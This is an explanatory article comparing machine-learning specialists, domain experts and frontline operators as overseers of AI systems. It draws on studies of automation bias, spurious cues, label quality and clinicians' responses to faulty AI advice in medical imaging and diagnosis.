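# Who should oversee an AI system: machine-learning specialists, domain experts or frontline operators

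## What does overseeing an AI system involve, and who could do it?

Overseeing an AI system means watching how it behaves and stepping in when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when checking a computer's reading of a lung scan, and so does a moderator who reviews posts removed by a social media platform's filter. An organisation that uses such a system has to give the job to somebody, and in some settings the law requires it to. The main candidates are machine-learning specialists, who understand how the system works inside; domain experts, who know its subject matter; and frontline operators, who have to act on its output.

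Most current AI systems are built with machine learning. Engineers adjust a statistical model until its answers match a large set of past examples, such as scans that doctors have already labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. They then apply the model to new cases. Such a system can be right nearly always and still fail in ways its makers did not intend or foresee, so somebody has to keep watching it after it goes into use.

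Who should oversee an AI system is an open question. In 2025 the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI systems already in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The agency's report on the results, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), lists responsibility for monitoring among the unsettled questions.

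### Monitoring and intervention

Twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law drew up a common framework after a seminar in Germany the same year. Their paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that combines monitoring and intervention to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention ranges from correcting one output to halting the process or retraining the system.

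An overseer is a person deliberately assigned to monitor an AI system and to intervene when it goes wrong. A nurse who happens to notice a strange result has done something useful, but the hospital has no oversight until it gives someone the job and trains them for it. The overseer need not be the user. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental-health chatbot while an overseer watches the conversation for signs of suicidal behaviour.

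Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital AI tool that examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Radiologists and emergency doctors use the tool to make urgent decisions. A second group includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for a decline in the tool's performance.

Their work falls into at least three layers:

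- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist who corrects an error in the AI-generated report on one patient is doing this, and the correction is an override.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. A system designer may see accuracy slipping over some weeks and retrain the model, or the hospital may change the way its staff use it.
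- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain the tool.

The layers connect through escalation, which means passing a case or concern to someone with more time, knowledge or authority. A radiologist who overrides the tool on the same kind of scan three times in a week can correct those reports, but has to tell someone who can fix the model.

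*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly. It also includes supervising a system and influencing what it does, but it excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions, even when the overseer does them. If tracking error rates over several months does not count as oversight, machine-learning specialists are largely ruled out before anyone has looked at what problems they catch. Under the wider definition, whether they should oversee a system depends on that evidence.

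### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues name five preconditions for oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervention. Signs of trouble must first be available to the overseer. For example, a radiologist who sees only the tool's score cannot know that a technician changed the scanner's settings last week. The overseer must then detect those signs among everything else on the screen, and must interpret them correctly, which depends on their experience and their existing beliefs about the system. Intervention requires capability, meaning the authority, skill, willingness and understanding of the situation needed to act. It also requires a feasible action that would reduce the risk in the time available without unacceptable drawbacks.

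Even people who know the subject can miss an AI system's errors if they have too little time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists, all of whom knew the subject being tested, to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

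Sterz and colleagues approach the matter from the person's side and set four conditions for an effective overseer.

The first is causal power, meaning the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. How much power is enough depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Power over one output is also different from stop authority, the power to suspend the whole system. Oversight can lack both powers, as it did at Ofqual, Britain's exam regulator, in 2020. Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. It had set up an external advisory group, but according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a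 briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the group had no power to alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access, the second condition, means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. This condition largely overlaps with the three preconditions for monitoring. The candidate groups differ most plainly on this condition, because a statistician and a surgeon know different things about the same tool.

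The other two conditions concern the overseer's state of mind. Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it through. People cannot do this reliably when they are exhausted, or when the work, such as watching a fleet of self-driving cars, is so dull that anyone's attention would wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the hiring software. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people whom the software ranks lower.

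The conditions may affect one another. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the outcome than those who had one. These were the participants' own impressions, not a measure of what they knew.

It is less certain how far all this holds in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that Sterz and colleagues did not validate their framework empirically. It also cites Ben Green's 2022 comparison of 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers. Green concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The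 four conditions are best read as requirements without which oversight would fail, since nobody has shown that a person who meets them all will catch a given error.

### The candidates

A machine-learning specialist understands how the developers built, trained and measured the system. In aviation the counterpart is the design or systems engineer. Given time, a domain expert can judge whether an output is right for the subject matter. An operator must act on the output as it arrives.

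| | Hospital | Airline | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning specialist | Data scientist who tracks the scan tool's error rates | Engineer who designs the flight-control system | Engineer who trains and tests the content filter |
| Domain expert | Senior radiologist who audits past reports | Training captain who reviews a recorded flight | Policy or language specialist who rules on hard cases |
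| Operator | Emergency doctor or ward nurse who responds to an alert | Pilot in the cockpit | Moderator who works through a queue of posts |

Two of these definitions depend on what a person knows, while the definition of an operator depends on the person's position when the output arrives, so the groups overlap. A doctor treating a patient is often both a domain expert and an operator, with the knowledge to judge the tool's answer and perhaps two minutes to do so. A ward nurse who receives an alert about a head scan is an operator without a radiologist's training. Gaube and colleagues therefore treat their categories as roles, and one person may fill several.

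In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a "gate", a person whose contribution a process needs to produce a decision, from a "switch", a person who can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. On their account, oversight is the switch's role. A doctor who must sign every report is a gate, and approving reports does not by itself make the doctor an overseer. The same doctor can also act as a switch, but someone who runs a process has less critical distance from it. If no second person is available on the spot, they suggest placing an independent overseer at another layer.

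Some people don't fit neatly into any of the three groups. Ditz and colleagues allow for overseers who are trained in how AI systems fail but have no expertise in the task itself, and Faas and colleagues call such people oversight experts. They look for similar things to machine-learning specialists but don't need to be able to build or repair a model.

### How AI systems fail

What each group can catch depends on the kind of failure. Six kinds recur in medicine, aviation and content moderation, and the head-scan tool can illustrate them all:

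- A wrong single output. The tool misses one bleed, or flags a scan that shows none.
- Bad input data. The scan is blurred, or it belongs to another patient, and even an excellent model would give the wrong answer for the person in the bed.
- Drift over time. Accuracy declines as the patients or the scanners change. Drift is a form of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data that engineers used to develop a model and the data it now meets. The mismatch can also exist from the first day, as when a hospital buys a tool developed on a very different population.
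- Systematic error in a subgroup. The overall figures look good, but the tool misses far more bleeds in one group of patients, such as the very old.
- A wrong objective or label. Engineers train and test a system against a ground truth, the answer they treat as correct. If they took it from hurried written reports, the tool will reproduce the omissions in those reports.
- A mismatch with how people work. The alert is right but reaches the doctor after the patient has gone to surgery, or there are so many alerts that the staff stop reading them.

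The first two can show up in a single case, but drift and subgroup errors usually can't, because a missed bleed looks the same to the doctor who finds it whether it is a fluke or the tenth that month. Wrong labels are even harder to detect, because the tool will score perfectly when tested against the same faulty reports.

Aviation fits this list only in part, because most of the cockpit automation in the accident record and in experiments with pilots follows rules that engineers specified in advance and does not use machine learning. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, describes AI as still moving from research and experimentation into practical aviation use. It adds that engineers may struggle to describe a learning system's behaviour fully through written requirements, which is how they specify conventional software. Rule-based automation has no training data or labels that could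 be outdated or wrong, but it can still act on faulty sensor readings, pursue an objective that does not suit the situation or confuse its crew. The comparison with AI is fair for those failures, and the EDPS's definition of oversight also covers rule-based systems.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the search for wrong or unfair outputs as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a faint signal from noise. When an overseer objects to a wrong output, that is a hit. Letting a wrong output pass is a miss, and objecting to a correct one is a false alarm. The terms describe the overseer's response, not the AI system's output, so a radiologist who rejects a tool's report of a bleed that is not there scores a hit.

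Counting only the errors an overseer corrects overstates the benefit of oversight, because overseers can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. If a tool reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, a radiologist might correct 30 of those errors but also override 30 of the 950 correct readings, about 3 per cent. The final reports would still contain 50 errors, 20 missed and 30 new. Oversight reduces the number of errors only if *H* × *e* is greater than *F* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the tool's error rate, *H* is the share of wrong outputs the overseer corrects and *F* is the share of correct outputs the overseer spoils. This condition becomes harder to meet as the tool improves. If the tool made only 10 errors in 1,000 scans and the radiologist's two rates stayed the same, the final reports would contain about 35 errors, compared with 10 from the tool alone.

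Some errors do more harm than others. A missed bleed can kill, while a needless second look takes minutes, so a hospital may accept many false alarms to catch a few more bleeds. But the new errors that overseers introduce are still a danger. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by psychologists for general readers, reports that people have trouble telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, increasingly so as systems advance, and that overseers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate or fair.

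One cause of misses is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine did not flag. A doctor might accept the tool's "no bleed" result even though a bleed is visible on the screen, or never look closely at a region because the tool did not highlight it. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with reliable systems, since it is then reasonable to direct attention elsewhere. They add that a long run without bad consequences can turn this into what psychologists call learned carelessness.

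Automation bias is harder to demonstrate than to allege, because an unbiased overseer would also agree frequently with a tool that was usually right. The EDPS cites as a classic case the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending and frequently agreed with it. To tell bias from sensible reliance, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong and what evidence against them the overseer had at the time.

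## How do the three groups understand the same AI system differently?

Machine-learning specialists, domain experts and operators hold different kinds of knowledge about an AI system, and having more of one kind does not make up for lacking another. The same figure can mean different things to different people. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites fieldwork in which business analysts took an AI system's accuracy score as a measure of how well or badly it performed overall, while data scientists used the score to think about types of error, such as false alarms and misses.

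People also look at different aspects of a system. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review of explanation methods, machine-learning experts focused on how the developers had built the system and on its intermediate results, while other users, including domain experts, preferred a simplified model of its overall behaviour.

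### Trust in numbers

Ehsan and colleagues tested whether a background in AI changes how people judge an AI system's explanations. Participants imagined that they were space explorers trapped in a protective dome on another planet. They depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava, and they watched videos of three robots succeeding and failing. All three robots made identical moves and differed only in how they explained them:

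- One gave reasons in plain language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One only announced its action, for example that it would stand still.
- One displayed five unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the system's estimates of how much reward each possible action would bring. They indicate which action the system rates highest, but not why.

The participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. One group was 96 undergraduates on an AI course, who had taken exams on the type of learning the robots used. The other was 83 online workers with no knowledge of AI or programming.

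Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall, but they disagreed about the other two. The students had about twice the odds of ranking the numerical robot higher, and the online workers had about twice the odds of ranking the announcing robot higher. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they judged the numerical robot more intelligent than the announcing one.

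The students and the online workers both trusted the numbers more than they should have, but for different reasons. The students saw the numbers as evidence of an algorithm at work and expected to use them for debugging, although only a few worked out what they meant. Some online workers thought the numbers must come from a higher intelligence because they could not understand them. The workers liked being able to check the announcing robot's words against its movements.

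This is an early result about impressions, and nobody in the study had to catch an error. The students were not yet practitioners, and the groups may have differed in ways other than their knowledge of AI. A later experiment, reported by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, recorded how long 283 people spent on an AI system's advice when predicting which university students would drop out. Experience with AI made no significant difference to that time. Most participants evidently did not read every explanation closely. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of those who received it did not follow it.

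### What specialists find in a model

Working data scientists can also trust technical output too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each participant US census data from 1994, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and one of two popular tools that chart how a model uses its inputs. The researchers built six problems into the exercise, all drawn from earlier interviews with six other data scientists about common problems in their work. Participants got credit for finding a problem if they expressed any confusion or suspicion about it.

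| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees several different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted working hours into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
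| Change over time | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too little evidence for debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 wrongly classified people | 8 of 11 |

The last two questions more or less pointed to the problem, and most participants recognised that a model can go out of date and that 20 cases are too few to go on. The other four problems were hidden in the data, and participants found them only 11 times out of a possible 44. They were still confident, rating their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One noticed that predicted income jumped at age 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

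Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Some saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were just as willing to deploy it. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model as ready. Fewer than 6 per cent could accurately explain the scores on any of the three types of chart.

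People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. This suggests that specialist knowledge helps, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. The study included no other group, so it cannot show whether a labour economist, who would have no reason to expect incomes to jump at 38, would have become suspicious sooner.

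### Cues that nobody suspects

Some faults are hard to see even for someone who reads the charts correctly. A model can learn to rely on a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The paper examines whether explanations would reveal such a cue to someone who did not already suspect it.

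To find out, they built models with known faults. In one case they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the youngest children in a dataset, so that a model for estimating bone age would learn to rely on the tag. They then confirmed the fault by adding the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in older age groups. They counted a model as faulty only if adding such a cue switched more than 85 per cent of its answers to the group associated with that cue.

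In the study's user experiment, 200 people judged a model that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, and everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a warning, people who saw no explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. Explanations lowered this to 3, which is doubt rather than rejection. Among people who had been warned, only one type of explanation lowered the rating to 2. This type measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names, so the user has to think of the concept first.

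The researchers also tested heat maps, which are meant to colour the parts of an image that influenced the output. These often highlighted the hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it. An overseer who already suspected that the model relied on the tag could therefore mistake a heat map for proof.

So a specialist with these tools first needs a good idea of which cue to suspect, and that often has to come from someone who knows the subject. Adebayo and colleagues say that deciding whether a cue is spurious takes domain expertise. A radiologist knows that a hospital's tag has nothing to do with how a child's bones grow, but the model can use it like any other pattern. Standard accuracy tests may not reveal the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that the test data often contain the same cue as the training data, so a model's scores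 can stay high until it moves to a setting where the cue is missing.

Newer methods try to list suspect cues automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) describes one for models that classify text. It looks at training examples that contain a word or other surface cue but don't have the correct label that usually goes with it. If the model predicts the usual label for these examples more often than it does when the cue is absent, the method selects the cue for further testing.

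Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, use a similar method for sound. They extract the moments that drove a model's decisions, use AI models to describe them in words, and collect the descriptions that recur. In tests on recordings where they had controlled the correlations, the method revealed that one model relied on laughter to recognise applause. Methods like these could save specialists from having to guess the cue. A person still has to decide which cues are spurious, and for a medical system that person needs medical knowledge.

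### Doubts about the right answer

Domain experts can often check an output without an explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who knew how to solve a problem could tell without help whether the AI system's answer was right. Participants who were unsure of their ability were more easily misled, especially by a short summary of the system's reasoning.

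Domain experts can also question the ground truth, which machine-learning specialists normally have to take as given. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital while its managers evaluated five AI tools. Most of the 23 managers were radiologists who still read scans, so they were domain experts with time to think.

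The tools' reported results were excellent. The usual measure was the AUC, the chance that a tool will give a higher score to a random patient with a disease than to a random patient without it. A perfect tool scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. A tool that judged the age of children's bones from hand X-rays had a reported AUC of 0.989, and one for mammograms had 0.93, well above the radiologists it was compared with. When the managers tried the tools on their own hospital's cases, all five disappointed them. The tool meant to outline brain tumours on MRI scans included half the scalp and left out important parts of the tumour.

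A neuroradiologist can see that kind of error at a glance. Errors in the bone-age tool were harder to identify. Its developers had used the average opinion of three pediatric radiologists as the ground truth, but radiologists use different reference atlases for this task, and the same person may judge the same X-ray differently on another day. One manager said, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are." When the tool disagreed with the hospital's own experts, it was unclear which was wrong.

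The managers also learned that the radiologists in the mammogram study had not looked at patients' earlier images. The developers wanted a fair comparison with the tool, but in ordinary practice skipping those images would count as malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues call the answers experts give "know-what" and the practices they use to reach those answers "know-how", and the training labels recorded only the know-what.

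This criticism applies less to two of the five tools, one for mammograms and one for breast ultrasound. The mammogram tool's developers used biopsy results as ground truth, and the ultrasound tool's developers used pathology or a year of follow-up. Both are much stronger evidence than a radiologist's opinion. But the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's judgement in its own trials of these tools, so some of the disappointing results may reflect weak labels at the hospital. Even the stronger evidence has limits, since SIIM, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, describes radiology reports, pathology results and patient outcomes as different and often imperfect views of the truth.

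The radiologists didn't see the problem at first either. They accepted the AUC figures and checked the qualifications of the people who had supplied the labels, and they began to question the labels themselves only when the trials went badly. Expertise can even make problems harder to see. *Transparent AI* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which laypeople trusted explanations that were faithful to the model, while domain experts trusted explanations that agreed with what they already knew. A radiologist might approve of a heat map centred on the lungs even if the model had relied on a tag in the corner of the image.

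The radiologists could judge well how much an error would matter. They took three of the five tools further despite the poor trials. The chest X-ray tool, for example, only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. The radiologists could tolerate some false alarms as long as the tool did not miss urgent cases.

### What operators know about the work

Operators know the conditions in which a system runs, such as how many cases are waiting, which steps people skip when they are busy, and what state the input was in, but developers seldom ask them. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on building machine-learning systems and found that researchers used experts mainly for textbook knowledge, for example to label data, and rarely looked for knowledge outside formal education and professional qualifications. Díaz and Smith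 also cite a 2022 study in which developers treated workers as mere data collectors, although the workers understood problems with the data that the developers did not.

Some of the objections in Lebovitz and colleagues' study were practical. The ultrasound tool required users to draw boxes around each lesion in two views, which took extra time that an AUC does not measure. The managers also contrasted the pristine research images used to develop the brain tumour tool with the messier conditions of measuring tumours in practice.

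Workarounds are hard to see from outside. If a system handles routine scans slowly, nurses may start to mark every scan as urgent. A data scientist who later sees a sudden rise in urgent cases might conclude that the patients have changed. The nurses could explain the rise if asked.

Operators may need information from specialists to use their own knowledge. Ehsan and colleagues imagine a loan officer in South Asia whose AI system rejects a wealthy farmer. The officer can see that the farmer's income is sound but comes from unusual sources. If the officer also knows that the developers trained the system on North American data, the officer has good reason to override the rejection.

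There is less evidence about operators than about the other two groups. None of the participants in the experiments above had a patient waiting or a queue to clear, so we can learn little from their results about how people judge an output under pressure.

### One output, three readings

The head-scan tool might give an 84-year-old woman who has fallen at home a 4 per cent probability of a bleed and highlight nothing on her scan.

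A machine-learning specialist takes the figure to describe many scans. If the tool's probabilities are accurate, about 40 of every 1,000 scans with this score will contain a bleed, so a bleed here would not prove the tool was faulty. The specialist would ask whether the figure also holds for people over 80, who may have been rare in the training data, and whether scores have changed since the hospital bought a new scanner. The answers could affect hundreds of patients but would not show whether this woman is bleeding.

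A senior radiologist looking at the CT scan sees that the surface of the brain seems to lie slightly further from the skull on one side than on the other. This could be a bleed, since blood that has been there for a week or two can be nearly the same shade of grey as the brain. The radiologist asks for an earlier scan to compare. If the people who labelled the training scans often missed bleeds like this, the tool will have learned to miss them too.

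The emergency doctor knows that the woman moved during the scan and that she takes blood thinners, which are not in her record. The patient has also become drowsier in the hour since. Her scan is near the bottom of the radiologist's queue because of the low score. The doctor cannot tell whether the tool or the image is at fault, but has enough reason to phone the radiologist and order another scan.

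## Which AI errors do clinicians catch when treating a patient?

Doctors treating one patient at a time correct some of an AI system's mistakes and adopt many others. This seems to depend largely on whether they have firm evidence to check its output against. A recorded heart sound provides very little such evidence. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) used these recordings in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* to study what happens when a tool that has worked well begins to malfunction.

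The researchers asked 48 people to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They call the participants physicians, although 37.5 per cent were medical students in their final year. Another 40 per cent were residents, who still work under supervision, and 23 per cent were experienced doctors. All learned at the start that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in testing. But the researchers had edited its advice by hand so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

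Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so they rejected 58 per cent of it and accepted 42 per cent. In the first block, the tool was right 90 per cent of the time, so to score 81 per cent they must have overruled at least about a tenth of its correct answers.

Few people realised that the tool had got worse. Six of the 48 mentioned it unprompted after the experiment, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in it fell only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 out of 5.

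### Forming an opinion first

Half the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and could then revise it. This method, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is meant to make doctors treat the advice as a second opinion instead of a starting point. It did not work in the last block, where these participants got 52 per cent right, about what they would have got by guessing, while those who saw the advice first got 65 per cent.

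The first answers are also the study's only measure of how well people did without help. These answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, and from the second block on they were more accurate than the final answers. So some participants classified a recording correctly and then changed their answer to match a faulty tool.

Loss of confidence may explain this. Participants became less confident in their first answers during the session even though those answers were no less accurate, and their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the tool. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who had read about the tool's 96 per cent accuracy took a different answer from it as a sign that they were wrong. Some earlier work fits this account. In two of the 45 studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making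 in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), less confident clinicians were more likely to switch to the AI system's answer. In another, clinicians did better when they saw the advice before making their own assessment.

The heart-sound experiment has several weaknesses. Every participant met the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so we can't tell which of the two made performance worse. A real tool would rarely decline from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to notice. On the other hand, a doctor at the bedside would know whether the patient was breathless or had a history of heart disease, while the participants had only a recording and a few details such as age group and sex. The study found no effect of experience, but with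 11 experienced doctors it could have detected only a large one.

### Wrong advice and missing alerts

An earlier experiment found that experience helps radiologists catch AI errors, but only partly. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 per cent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

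These figures look much worse than the 58 per cent in the heart-sound study, but a heart sound has only two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time, while BI-RADS has several categories. Sánchez also warns against applying the mammogram figures to ordinary screening. The system was simulated, no patient's care depended on the readings, and 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than would be normal in a hospital. The experiment is good evidence that even very experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so at work.

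Readers are also influenced when a tool marks nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the tool missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent on their own but only 39 per cent with the tool. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it suggests that readers may find it harder to spot a cancer the AI has missed than they would without the tool.

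Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be how doctors ordinarily take advice when they are unsure, whether it comes from a machine or a person.

### Learning from outcomes

Doctors often find out later what happened to a patient, which might help them notice when an AI tool is faulty. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this idea in two experiments with a total of 223 doctors.

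In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

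The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients whom the system had labelled "highly sensitive" and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both. On average, they overrated the drug in the "highly sensitive" group, at 70, but were almost exactly right about the others, at 51.

The doctors' own treatment decisions made the false classification look true. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, simply because more of the "highly sensitive" group had received the drug. A doctor who compared only the recoveries in the two groups would have concluded that the system was right. To find the error, the doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

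The second experiment, with 118 other doctors, used a drug that had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors gave it to 78 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 per cent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating was zero for both. They could have discovered that the drug didn't work by withholding it from more patients, but on average they left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

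Vinas and colleagues recruited the doctors online and relied on self-reported professions. They acknowledge that following the classification may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that somebody had validated the system. That would justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. An earlier version of the experiment with members of the public had produced the same pattern. The doctors' training gave them no visible advantage, but medical knowledge was of no use in this task, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do with a disease they knew.

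### Does expertise protect?

Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 34 compared more expert clinicians with less expert ones, with mixed results. Nine studies found that AI assistance improved both groups' performance by a similar amount, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. Five studies found that experts agreed with the AI system less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear difference. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice.

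Jackson and colleagues propose that expertise mainly affects how readily a clinician accepts advice of any kind. Experts tend to trust AI systems less, so they are more likely to reject advice, whether it is wrong or right. The net effect depends on whether they are better than the tool to begin with. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is uneven. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI systems.

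Research on radiographers, the staff who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them, shows part of this pattern. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers each assessed three X-ray examinations of injured hands, arms and similar areas. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heat map from the AI system, and finally saw its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The system had performed well on its original test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in the study.

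| | Students | Qualified radiographers |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the system was right | +13.0 points | +14.7 points |
| Change in accuracy when the system was wrong | −9.6 points | −4.3 points |
| Said that the system's diagnosis had changed their mind | 32.7% | 19.3% |

The qualified radiographers changed their minds less often, yet they gained at least as much from good advice and lost less than half as much from bad advice. One would hope for this from experts, but the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, and the data date from 2021. Many participants also viewed the X-rays on their phones, which may help explain why their initial accuracy was only 52 per cent.

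*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast from a smaller experiment, which tested a tool that highlights possible signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, none of the trainees reached the right answer, while fully trained clinicians did so 67 per cent of the time. When the tool was right, trainees reached the right answer 69 per cent of the time and trained clinicians 56 per cent. There were only 21 participants, and about ten of their decisions involved wrong advice, so the size of the gap means little.

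Experience may protect clinicians best against false alarms they can inspect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. On scans where the tool raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan clear in 63 per cent of readings without the tool and 23 per cent with it, while very experienced readers did so in 63 per cent either way. Some of the false alarms marked harmless variations in anatomy, such as a funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches from another, and a reader who has seen many of these can look at the marked spot and dismiss it. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had to choose a category for the whole image, which may be one reason experience helped them less.

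### Correct advice that doctors reject

A doctor who distrusts a tool will also reject some correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied this in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Twenty-two doctors, four of them experts in the condition, looked for early cancer in videos of the gullet with and without an AI tool.

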